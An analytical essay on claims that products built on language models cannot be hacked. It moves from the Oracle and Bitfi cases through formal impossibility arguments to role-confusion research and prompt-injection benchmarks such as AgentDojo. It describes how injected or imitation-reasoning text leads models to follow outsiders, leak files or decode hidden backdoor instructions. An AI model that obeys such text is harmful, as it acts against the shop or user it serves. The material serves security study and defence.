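# Assessing claims that a system built on an outside language model cannot be hacked

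## What a claim of complete security says

Many companies sell software that runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most of these companies are builders, meaning that they rent the model from a model supplier, the company that trains or hosts it, and make their own product around it. Some of these products are agents, which are language models connected to other software so that their output can cause actions such as sending an email. Some builders advertise their products as unhackable.

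To hack a system is to make it do something its owner's security policy forbids, such as paying out money or disclosing a customer's records. A categorical claim is a statement that no attack will ever succeed, whoever the attacker is and whichever component is attacked. A bounded claim specifies the attacker, the harm it excludes, the parts of the system it covers and the period for which it holds. Companies made categorical claims long before language models, and two well-documented examples show what tends to happen to such claims.

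### Oracle and Bitfi

In November 2001 Larry Ellison, chief executive of the database company Oracle, told the Comdex trade show that hackers would never be able to break into Oracle's website. He said the site had taken more than 1,000 attacks a day without any downtime (Niccolai, 2001). The advertising campaign he launched there used the word "Unbreakable", and an emailed version included the line "Can't break it. Can't break in" (The Register, *Oracle security claim to be debunked*, 2002).

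Oracle's evidence was that attackers kept failing. Seven weeks into the campaign, the company said its website was receiving 30,000 attacks a week, up from about 3,000, according to The Irish Times' *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers*. "Zero times they broke in," Ellison said in IndustryWeek's *Oracle Gives 'Unbreakable' Database To Feds*. But Oracle's marketing chief told The Irish Times that the site was holding up because most of the attackers were trying flaws in Windows NT, and Oracle ran the site on Unix. Most of their failures were therefore evidence about an operating system that Oracle was not using. The attack count is also unreliable. In Chapman (2003), *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*, Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, describes a rise from 2,000 to 30,000 port scans a week, and a port scan only checks which network connections a machine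 will accept.

Customers were buying Oracle's software, not its website. In December 2001 David Litchfield, a British security researcher, disclosed a buffer overflow in Oracle's application server (an error in which overlong input spills into memory and can run as commands). He had found at least seven more flaws, for which Oracle was still preparing patches. His firm published a batch of advisories in February 2002, and the worst flaw let an outsider reach data in Oracle9i without a username or password, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Flaws Found in Oracle DB, App Server* (2002) reported. A month later CERT/CC (2002), the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates warnings about software flaws, listed 19 Oracle flaws, including well-known default passwords. In January, Davidson had told Salkever, in *Backing Up Oracle's "Unbreakable" Vow* (2002), that Oracle's product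 groups worked through a checklist covering both buffer overflows and default accounts, and that the company allowed no deviation from it.

Oracle patched the flaws but kept the slogan. Davidson explained that "Unbreakable" referred to fourteen independent security evaluations that the database server had passed, and to a commitment to secure development. Litchfield accepted this explanation and wrote that the evaluations put Oracle far ahead of its competitors. But Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, told The Register that the word has a meaning in English and that Oracle was lying. By 2003 Davidson had conceded to Chapman that absolute security was not possible, but still defended the word as a statement about assurance. Fortune's *Oracle's security conundrum* (2015) described a new set of Oracle flaws, some of which remote attackers could exploit without credentials.

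Bitfi made a stronger claim for its wallet, a $120 handheld device for holding cryptocurrency. In 2018 its backer, the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee, called it the world's first unhackable device and offered $100,000, later $250,000, to anyone who could hack it. In text reproduced by the researcher who writes at rya.nc, Bitfi stated that "our security is absolute" and that the bounty was meant to show that attempts were futile, not to find vulnerabilities.

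Under the terms, contestants had to buy a wallet, pay another $50 (later $10) to have coins loaded onto it, and take the coins from that device. Finding that the wallets generated guessable keys would not have won the prize, nor would hijacking the automatic updates. Cybergibbons (2018), in *The Bitfi hardware wallet isn't unhackable*, pointed out that this left only one attack in scope, recovering the key from a genuine, unaltered device, and that Bitfi said the device did not store the key. An unclaimed prize would have been evidence of resistance to that attack only. Bitfi would have come closer to a bounded claim by saying that stealing the passphrase from the device was all but impossible in real-world conditions. Ken Munro (2018), of the security firm Pen Test Partners, wrote in *“Unhackable” Bitfi crypto wallet. What’s all the fuss about?* that he would not have objected to that claim.

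Munro's firm bought some Bitfi wallets and found that the device was a cut-down Android phone whose case had no significant protection against tampering. *Hacking the Bitfi. Part 1* (Munro, 2018) describes how a retailer or previous owner could add hardware that captures the passphrase, which Bitfi's published answers to customers had called impossible. According to the BBC's *Bitcoin wallet Bitfi withdraws 'unhackable' claim*, when a group of researchers reported a successful hack, Bitfi and McAfee refused to accept it because no coins had left the wallet. The group then released evidence of a second attack, which recovered keys from the device's memory. Bitfi closed its bounties and stopped calling the wallet "unhackable", citing the controversy in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bitfi Retracts ‘Unhackable’ Claims*. McAfee went on calling it "clearly unhackable". Almost a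 year later, one of the researchers complained in Cybergibbons's *Bitfi* that the company had still not warned its customers and that no independent tester had checked its claimed fix.

### The logical form

Let *a* stand for an attacker, *x* for an input (an email, a file, a network request), *t* for a moment and *c* for a component of the system. Let P(*a*, *x*, *t*, *c*) mean that the security policy holds when attacker *a* applies input *x* to component *c* at moment *t*. The categorical claim is then

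∀*a* ∀*x* ∀*t* ∀*c* P(*a*, *x*, *t*, *c*)

or in words: for every attacker, every input, every moment and every component, the policy holds. Its negation is

∃*a* ∃*x* ∃*t* ∃*c* ¬P(*a*, *x*, *t*, *c*)

which needs a single case. Litchfield's first buffer overflow was such a case, and it would have refuted "Can't break in" even if every other line of Oracle's code had been perfect. A patch does not rescue the old claim. It produces a new version of the software, about which the company can make a new claim.

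A failed attack confirms P for only one combination of the four variables, and there are a great many combinations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible 100-word emails is 50,000 to the power of 100, or roughly 10 to the power of 470, while 30,000 attacks a week for a century come to about 156 million. Most of those emails are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the ones that matter. P also covers future moments, when attackers will have techniques that no one has tried yet. Failed attacks can support an estimate of how often similar attacks succeed, but that estimate is compatible with the next attack succeeding.

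A bounded claim restricts each variable by specifying the attackers, kinds of input and component it covers, and the date until which it holds. A threat model states who the attackers are, what they can reach and know, and what counts as success. Restricting the variables can make a claim testable and sometimes provable, but it can also make the claim nearly worthless, as when Bitfi limited the inputs to one attack. A threat model can also undermine the product it is meant to support. Bitfi's Daniel Khesin later promoted the wallet as the only one that could withstand state actors with forensic laboratories. Cybergibbons replied that such a state could tamper with the wallet instead, which was easier.

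A company can respond in different ways to a counterexample to its security claim. *Guarantees in Security*, a 2024 philosophy paper, argues that security claims have to develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. Oracle's engineers did roughly this when they patched their software, which made people safer. Two other responses made no one safer: Oracle's marketers kept the word "unbreakable" but changed what it referred to, and Bitfi for a while declined to accept the counterexample.

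### Herley's argument

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley worked out which security claims observation can test. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, because the bad outcome may simply not have happened yet.

Let Y be the set of systems that will never have a bad outcome. Herley calls such a set untestable, meaning that nobody can ever observe that something belongs to it. Let X be the set of systems that have a particular protective measure.

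- The claim that the measure is *necessary* for security is Y ⊆ X: every secure system has it. To refute this, someone must exhibit a secure system without the measure. That requires observing membership of Y, so no possible observation refutes the claim.
- The claim that the measure is *sufficient* for security is X ⊆ Y: every system that has it is secure. One successful attack on a system with the measure refutes this.

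Despite what the paper's title might suggest, the claim that a product is "unhackable" is falsifiable, because the seller is asserting that whatever went into the product is sufficient. People falsified that claim for both Oracle and Bitfi. Herley's argument is against a different claim, that a customer who lacks some product is not secure. For example, a firm selling guardrails (rules, filters or classifiers that block unwanted input, output or actions) might tell a builder that no assistant is safe without them, and nothing that happens to an assistant without guardrails could prove the firm wrong.

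Herley considers several ways around the problem. One is to define security as meeting a list of design goals. An observer can check the goals, but an attacker may step outside them and cause harm even though the system meets every one. Another is to call a system secure only if a bad outcome cannot happen, which does not help because nobody can observe an impossibility. Formal proof does better, within limits. It needs assumptions about the attacker, which Herley divides into two kinds. A successful attack will expose a wrong assumption that attackers cannot do something, but no observation will ever expose a wrong assumption that they can. Proofs of sufficiency can therefore be sound and valuable. Herley's example is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a way for two parties to agree on a shared secret, where the proof assumes that a certain computation is too hard to carry out.

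The weaker claim that a measure *improves* security is also unfalsifiable unless the person making it states when users of the measure should do observably better than people without it. A lifeboat makes no difference on a voyage where the ship stays afloat, so equal outcomes on such voyages don't show that lifeboats are useless. To make a claim about a guardrail testable, a builder has to say in advance which attack it should stop and what difference in outcomes a customer should be able to see.

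Herley's reasoning also applies to the sceptics' favourite reply. Alan Woodward of Surrey University, one of the researchers who hacked the Bitfi wallet, told the BBC that "nothing is unhackable". To refute that by observation, someone would have to produce an unhackable system and show that it was one, which nobody can do. Support for the claim therefore has to come from an argument about how systems work. For language models, researchers have tried to supply such an argument with proofs that certain kinds of defence cannot be complete.

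### Kerckhoffs's principle

Every threat model has to include an assumption about what the attacker knows. Cryptographers traditionally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a properly designed system stays secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. They rely on the secrecy of the key because an owner can replace a leaked key far more easily than a leaked design. Bitfi called its wallet open source but published only a document of formulas. The researcher at rya.nc still wrote a compatible version of the wallet's key calculation in a few hours by studying a program the company had released.

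For a product built on a language model, the principle means that a tester should assume an attacker has read the builder's instructions to the model and knows which model and filters the product uses. A filter that works only until somebody learns its rules depends on its design staying secret.

### An email assistant and its parts

For example, a builder might sell an online shop an assistant that reads the shop's incoming email, looks up orders and can refund up to $500. The shop's staff can also type requests to it, such as asking for a summary of the day's complaints. The assistant uses a hosted model, which stays on the supplier's computers. It reaches the model through an open-source gateway library, which is free, public code that sends requests to the supplier and returns the replies. The library lets the builder change supplier without rewriting the product.

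| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Brings questions, complaints and attachments | Anyone who knows the shop's address |
| Order records | Hold purchases, addresses and delivery notes | The shop, though customers write some fields |
| Instructions to the model | Set out the refund rules and the tone of replies | The builder |
| Application code | Assembles the text for the model, reads its output, runs the tools | The builder |
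| Refund tool | Sends money back to a customer | The builder and a payment company |
| Gateway library | Passes text and the supplier's access key between builder and supplier | Outside maintainers; the builder chooses the version |
| Hosted model | Writes replies and requests for lookups or refunds | The model supplier |
| Servers, passwords and accounts | Keep everything running | The builder, a cloud company and the shop |

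The builder has sole control of two of the eight rows. If it advertises the assistant as unhackable, it is vouching for all eight, including a model it cannot inspect and library code written by people it may never have met.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When an email arrives, the application code joins the builder's instructions, the relevant order record and the email into one text. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. It repeats this step until the reply is complete. The code can label the email as outside material, but the labels are also tokens and influence the calculation in the same way as the rest of the sequence. Training can make a model much more likely to read the labelled part without obeying it, but the software has no separate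 channel that would enforce this.

Schneier, in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this with the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. People could make free calls with a toy whistle that happened to produce the right tone. AT&T could alter the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness lasted until engineers moved the control signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. In 2024, Schneier thought nobody could make the same separation in language models, because their usefulness depends on letting data affect what they do. He thought defenders could stop individual known attacks but could not block the whole class. This was an expert's judgement in an essay, without a proof or measurement to support it.

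Three terms for attacks on models recur in the security literature, and harmless versions on the shop's assistant show how they differ.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the builder's or user's. For example, a builder might tell the model to write in plain business English. A prankster at a staff member's keyboard then types a request that overrides this instruction, and the assistant answers in rhyme for the rest of the conversation.

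*Indirect prompt injection* is prompt injection placed in material that the model reads. Here the prankster has no access to the staff's screen and only emails the shop a sentence meant for the assistant. The assistant's reply ends with the name of a flower, though no one at the shop asked for that and possibly no one there has opened the email.

A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, if the supplier has trained the model not to write insults, and an employee rephrases a request until it writes an insulting limerick, the employee has jailbroken it. The user breaks the supplier's rule in a jailbreak, but is usually the victim in an indirect injection.

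### Failures of the model and failures of the system

The flower at the end of the email is a failure of the model, which followed an outsider's instruction. It is hardly a failure of the system, since the shop has lost nothing that a security policy would protect. The same distinction applies when money is at stake. Suppose that an email leads the model to request a refund of $5,000. If the refund tool itself enforces a $500 limit, it rejects the request, and the system does not fail even though the model did. But if the limit exists only as a sentence in the builder's instructions, nothing blocks the payment.

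An attack can also succeed without any fault in the model. An intruder who finds a default password on the order database, a type of flaw on CERT/CC's 2002 list, can copy every customer's address. An intruder who inserts malicious code into the gateway library can do the same if the library runs with access to those records. Even thorough tests of the model by its supplier provide no evidence about either attack. A successful prompt injection in a laboratory also does not establish that the shop would have lost money, because that depends on what the surrounding code permits.

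For the refund tool, a bounded claim might be that, until the end of the year, nobody whose only access is emailing the shop can cause a single refund above $500, or a refund to any card other than the one that paid. An engineer can test this largely by examining the refund tool and the ways to reach it, without predicting how the model will respond to a particular email. The claim still allows a hundred false refunds of $500 in one afternoon, $50,000 in all, unless the builder also caps the daily total.

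## Theoretical arguments that no defence stops every attack

A proof that no defence stops every attack would refute a builder's claim that a product cannot be hacked, without anyone having to test the product. Since 2023 researchers have published several theorems that they interpret as such proofs, and Britain's cyber security agency has reached a similar conclusion by comparing language models with databases. The theorems make different assumptions about the attacker, the model and the defence, and these determine which products each theorem applies to.

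### Vassilev's theorem

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out to prove that no set of guardrails can be complete. He adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite, consistent list of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic. The peer-reviewed journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026.

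In Vassilev's setting, a policy Π determines which prompts a system should refuse, and Γ is the set of all those prompts. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 exactly when T is true and p is a proof of it that C can verify. Vassilev treats every kind of guardrail, from content filters to safety training, as a checker.

His theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement for which the checker accepts no proof. The argument follows a version of Gödel's result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

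1. Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would contain a longest prompt, and adding a harmless sentence to the front of that prompt would make a longer one that the policy should also block.
2. Choose a number n. For a prompt x in Γ, let T be the statement that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true of infinitely many prompts in it.
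3. Write a program that works through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, shortest first, until C accepts a proof of T for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt. A larger n lengthens this program only by the extra digits needed to write n, and even a million takes only 20 bits. For large enough n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
4. If the program ever stopped, a program of fewer than n bits would have output x, so T would be false of x even though C had accepted a proof of it. C accepts only valid proofs, so the program never stops. This means that C accepts no proof of T for any prompt in Γ, although T is true of infinitely many of them.

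T is true of a prompt that no short program can generate. If n is a million, T is false of one word repeated a million times, which a short program can print, and almost certainly true of a million words drawn at random.

Vassilev infers from this theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system release what the policy was meant to protect.

### From an unprovable statement to a successful attack

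The inference is invalid. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and a guardrail does not need to know that length to block x. Earlier in the paper, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement to check: that x is a prompt the policy deems unacceptable. But he never proves that any such statement is unprovable. Step 3 even relies on a procedure for listing the prompts in Γ, since the program has to work through them.

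The theorem holds even for a policy that nobody can evade, so it cannot be the reason that attackers evade other policies. Suppose that a shop handles all refunds by telephone and forbids its assistant to read any email containing the word "refund". A filter that searches for that word enforces this policy without error. Infinitely many possible emails contain the word, so Γ is infinite and the theorem applies. For some of those emails, no checker can prove that T is true, but the filter still blocks them.

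A system that refuses every prompt is a simpler exception, because no prompt gets past its one rule. Such a system would be useless, but Vassilev's assumptions don't require a system to be useful, so his conclusion as worded is false for this one. A theorem about products that people might buy has to assume that the defence lets ordinary requests through.

Vassilev also gives an informal argument that does concern attacks. Real policies are about what a request means, and people can phrase the same request as a poem, a story, a professional enquiry or a polite appeal. He argues that a finite list of rules cannot anticipate all of these, because language is endlessly ambiguous. This argument is plausible and is a better reason than the theorem to doubt a guardrail, but it rests on experience with attacks rather than on Gödel.

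The theorem's second version is for real models, which can take in only a limited amount of text, called the context window. The set of possible prompts is then finite, though far too large to test. Vassilev divides the proof into two cases. In one, each prompt in Γ is the output of some program of n bits or fewer, so T is false of every prompt. He counts the theorem as satisfied here because the checker accepts no proof of T. But the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker cannot verify, and a checker that rejects proofs of a false statement is working correctly. This case arises whenever n is somewhat larger than the context window, because for any text there is a slightly longer program that prints it.

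In the other case, T is true of at least one prompt, and the proof continues as before. It needs an n larger than the search program but small enough that T is still true of some prompt. Such an n may well exist for a window of millions of characters, but the result would still be about the lengths of programs.

In a June 2026 news release about the paper, NIST claimed that, for any AI system, some prompt will make it break its rules. In it, Vassilev says the proof shows that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Both statements are much stronger than the theorem. They may still be true of every useful system, but a critic who cites them against an "unhackable" product is relying on NIST's authority, not on a proof.

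The release also recommends that organisations keep red teams looking for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly from successful attacks. The aim is to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. This advice is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it, and it implies a claim limited to attackers with a stated budget, because a defence that is too expensive for one attacker to break may be affordable for another.

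### The comparison with databases

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a different argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, the visitor can type part of a command where the site expects a surname, and the database may carry it out. Such attacks led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government in the 2010s, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

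These attacks are now rare because programmers can prevent them with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database works out what the command does before filling the gap, so it treats anything put there as a surname, even if it looks like a command. Programmers do not have to recognise attacks for this to work, and an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing.

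David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they take in a single stream of text. In his view, training, labels and attack detectors only add a distinction between instructions and data on top of a technology that does not make one. He prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a term based on an older class of flaw in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into acting for them. For example, a person who cannot issue refunds might email the shop's assistant, which can, and try to trick it into issuing one.

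He states the conclusion more firmly in some parts of the post than in others. He calls it "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and in his summary he says there is "a good chance" of this. Elsewhere he argues that the risk cannot be mitigated and that no product or appliance will remove it completely. The Record opened its report with the cautious version, that models "may never be fully protected", and quoted the firmer one further down.

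The cautious version is better supported. The comparison shows that the fix for SQL injection is unavailable for present models, which refutes a builder's claim that its assistant separates instructions from data as a database does. It does not show that every trained model will obey some injected instruction. That conclusion also requires that training always leaves exceptions an attacker can find, which has to be tested by experiment.

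David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for sellers who understand how their product reduces it. He tells builders to rely more on ordinary code that limits what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

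### How models identify who is speaking

Suppliers do try to separate the stream by tagging each stretch of text with a role: the builder's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its replies, or material, such as a web page, from a tool. Training is supposed to teach the model to obey users and to treat tool material only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell investigated whether models recognise the roles by their tags.

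The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally at each token to estimate which role the model has assigned to that token. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the tags of all five roles in turn. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could not identify a role by style or subject and had to learn how the tags changed the model's internal numbers.

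The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning sounded like reasoning however it was tagged, and changing the tags made almost no difference to the probe's results. The average probability that the passage was reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as the user's. In the last case, the probability that it was user text was only 2%.

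The same pattern appeared in four models with 200 real conversations. When users' messages were tagged as tool output, the probe still gave them a 76–88% probability of being user text. An email to the shop's assistant could be misidentified in the same way if its sender writes like a member of staff.

Ye and colleagues tested whether attackers can exploit the confusion. They combined 313 harmful requests with text that imitates a model's own reasoning, sent them to six OpenAI models, and did not revise any that failed. Three of the models each complied with more than 80% of the requests, and the three versions of GPT-5 complied with between 17% and 52%. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks had succeeded at most 4% of the time.

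The argument in the imitation reasoning had little effect on whether the attack worked. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when the researchers reworded the text to keep the argument and remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file while it was summarising a web page. The hidden command was the same each time and only the surrounding text varied. They grouped the attempts by the probability the probe assigned to the command being user text. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest probability and 70% in the group with the highest. Because this probability is measured before the model writes anything, the researchers could predict which attacks were likely to work.

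These experiments partly fill a gap in the NCSC's comparison by identifying a way in which training leaves exceptions, but they do not prove that training always must. The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the paper leaves larger models to future work. It also lists as an open question how design and training might give models a clean internal separation between roles, so it does not rule out such a separation.

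Press coverage was less careful. MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (2026) begins by reporting that the researchers think full security is impossible, but Ye says in the article that there is "a real probability" of the problem being unsolvable. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who works on language model security, told the magazine that he liked the paper. He added that suppliers now combine several defences and that "leading models are much harder to prompt-inject now", though he was not sure this would be enough for highly sensitive uses.

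Cui and her colleagues acknowledged that the models they studied came out in 2025. She and Ye said they had since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but gave no success rates. Tramèr's remark is compatible with the paper, because a defence can make successful attacks much rarer without changing how the model tells speakers apart. A claim that a system cannot be hacked is false even if successful attacks are rare.

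### Filters on what a model writes

Some builders leave the model as it is and put a filter after it to block forbidden output. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove in *LLM Censorship* that, under certain assumptions, such a filter must permit everything or nothing. They assume that the model can apply to its output any reversible transformation a user describes, such as a cipher. The user may know how to reverse the transformation, while the filter sees only the output. They also require the filter to treat an encoded version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the recipient can decode it.

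Suppose the filter allows a soup recipe and blocks a guide to tax fraud. Some reversible transformation turns the guide into that recipe. The filter cannot detect whether the model has applied the transformation, and the user may be able to undo it, so the filter has to block the recipe too. The same reasoning applies to every other text the filter would allow, so it has to block them all.

The filter fails here because it has to rule out every possible code. A real shop would not withhold a soup recipe because a customer might have arranged to read it as a guide to tax fraud. In practice, the threat is that a user gets the model to disguise its answer with a simple code, which does not work if the model refuses or makes encoding mistakes. The all-or-nothing result also does not apply to a filter that checks the user's request along with the output.

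Glukhov and colleagues make a separate argument about requests that contain programs. Rice's theorem, a classical result about computation, implies that no procedure can correctly judge what every program does. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but note that antivirus companies have found judging programs very hard in practice.

They describe another attack that needs no code. A user asks for several harmless pieces in separate conversations, then assembles them into something the filter would have blocked. A filter that judges one text at a time cannot prevent this, although the user has to know how the pieces fit together. A hundred false refunds of $500 exploit the same weakness in the shop's assistant, because each refund is within the limit even though the total exceeds it.

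Glukhov and colleagues do not rule out two kinds of defence. A builder can restrict a model to inputs and outputs approved in advance, which makes it much less useful, or can use access controls to limit what untrusted text can affect. The all-or-nothing theorem also hardly applies to a check on actions, such as the shop's $500 limit, because the refund tool checks the amount and does not have to decode the attacker's email.

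### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that inspect prompts before the model receives them. They require a filter to accept, with high probability, innocent prompts from a varied source, which rules out a filter that refuses everything. They also assume that the filter is significantly faster than the model, because a builder with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter as the product.

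Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set and slow to solve. The setter picks two large primes p and q, multiplies them to get N, and chooses a random number r and a large number t. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod N

As far as cryptographers know, anyone who has only N must start with r and square it t times in succession, and more computers do not speed this up. The setter knows p and q, so can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). If N has 2,048 bits and t is a trillion, the setter needs a few thousand multiplications, compared with a trillion for everyone else.

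Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for puzzles hidden in the word choices of ordinary-looking prompts. The model has time to solve each puzzle, and the solution is the key to an encrypted instruction, which the model decrypts and obeys. If the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a filter without time to solve them cannot distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

A similar proof applies to output filters, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It uses a specially chosen model and a specially chosen definition of harm, under which an output is harmful when it contains a puzzle that conceals something harmful. In another variant the model shares a secret key with the attacker, which amounts to a hidden backdoor in the supplied model.

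The authors conclude that filters without access to a model's internal workings cannot make it safe. Their theorem is narrower, because it establishes only that *some* model defeats every fast filter. The model they construct solves puzzles hidden in its customers' prose, which they admit is contrived, and no supplier is known to sell a model that does this. The authors reply that contrived flaws have become real ones before, and they cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

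If the cryptographic assumption holds, the theorem refutes any claim that a fast filter will secure whatever model a customer connects to it. The theorem does not settle a narrower claim that the filter works with one named model, so someone has to test that combination.

Other filters rewrite a dangerous input instead of rejecting it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains a short proof about these filters for finite sets of inputs. Let D be a defence that leaves every safe input unchanged. If D turns an unsafe input u into a safe input D(u), it will leave D(u) alone when someone submits that directly. Two different inputs, u and D(u), therefore both come out as D(u), so a complete defence has to discard the difference between them. As the paper notes, discarding that difference is how the defence works. For example, a filter that replaces every malicious email with the words "message removed"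 loses only the attack. The proof takes for granted that the filter can recognise malicious emails, which is the hard part.

### Gatekeepers for programs that agents write

Some agents write and run programs, so a builder may want a gatekeeper that reads each program before it runs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks whether such a gatekeeper can sort all programs correctly if it must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He assumes that the agent can write any program and that programs have no time limit.

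Suppose a rule forbids some operation. If a program breaks the rule, the gatekeeper can prove it by running the program until it does. Proving that a program will never break the rule is harder. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been unable to settle that since the eighteenth century. More generally, an agent can write "solve this puzzle, then do the forbidden thing" for any puzzle. A gatekeeper that could certify all the safe programs of this form could also identify every computation that never ends, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible.

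Two other rules are that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that the program must eventually answer every request. Pérez-Acle proves that, for each rule, neither obedience nor violation can always be confirmed.

If programs may run for at most T steps, a gatekeeper can always be right by running each one for T steps and seeing what happens. No gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that in the worst case, because an agent can write a program that gets the gatekeeper's verdict on that same program and then does the opposite. This makes the verdict wrong whenever it arrives before the program's time runs out.

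The theorem excludes a perfect sorter, which is not the same as a secure gate. A gatekeeper may refuse every program that it cannot prove safe. It will then turn away some safe programs, but it will not admit a dangerous one. Pérez-Acle makes this precise with a set O of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit and a set P of programs that obey the rule. The gatekeeper needs a set A that it can check, with

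O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so that A includes everything in O and nothing outside P. It does not have to identify every member of P. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of the Linux operating system, works in this way, admitting only programs that it can prove safe. Other builders let a program run and block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it.

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million programs at random to measure how often ordinary programs break the rule against the forbidden operation. He found that 1.6% did, and a test run of 128 steps caught every violation among the programs whose behaviour he could determine. The difficult cases were programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. An agent has no reason to write such a program on its own, but an attacker who controls it through prompt injection does.

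The shop's refund tool does not face this problem, because the model sends it an amount and a card number, not a program. Checking whether the amount exceeds $500 takes one comparison. If the builder later lets the assistant write and run its own code, the builder can still claim that no program will perform a particular forbidden operation, as long as it accepts that its gatekeeper will also refuse some harmless programs.

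## Laboratory tests with fixed and adaptive attacks

Researchers attack systems in a laboratory to measure how often attacks succeed against the defences that builders use, which the theorems do not establish. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker may revise an attack that fails. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the text against one defence until the attack works or the budget runs out. When the developers of one defence ran a static test, attackers reached their goal in 2% of cases. When other researchers attacked the same defence adaptively, they succeeded in 96% of cases.

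### A static test, step by step

Much of this research uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for agents that handle material from strangers. It has four simulated settings: an office with email, calendar and files; a workplace on the chat program Slack; a travel agency; and a bank.

Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task. The user task is something a customer might ask for, such as paying a bill stored in a file. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The researchers plant the attacker's instruction where an outsider could have put it, in an email, web page or file that the agent will read while working for the user. The office setting has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which make 240 pairs. There are another 105 pairs for Slack, 140 for travel and 144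 for banking, for a total of 629.

When the agent has finished, ordinary code inspects the simulated setting and checks, for example, whether the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want a language model to do the scoring, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well. They report three figures:

- the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
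- the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite an attack;
- the attack success rate, which here means the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached.

The first figure is needed because an agent that does nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

In 2024, one generic attack succeeded in 48% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o when it used the correct names of the user and the model. It succeeded about half as often when it got either name wrong. The success rate was 92% in the Slack setting, but the attack never succeeded on one of the travel tasks, which required two unrelated malicious actions. The average over all 629 cases therefore depends a good deal on which cases the benchmark's designers included.

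An attack's success rate also depends on where testers plant the text. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) kept the text of a fixed attack identical and changed only its location. They placed it either in a tool's output, as an email or web page would be, or in the tool's description, where the model reads what the tool is for. Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed 9% of the attacks in tool output and 75% of those in tool descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed 55% and 7%. Across the 13 models tested, the safer model in one condition was the less safe one in the other in 35 of 78 possible pairs. A few models account for most of the risk that testing only one location would miss, and for the median model the worse location added only 1.4 percentage points to the success rate.

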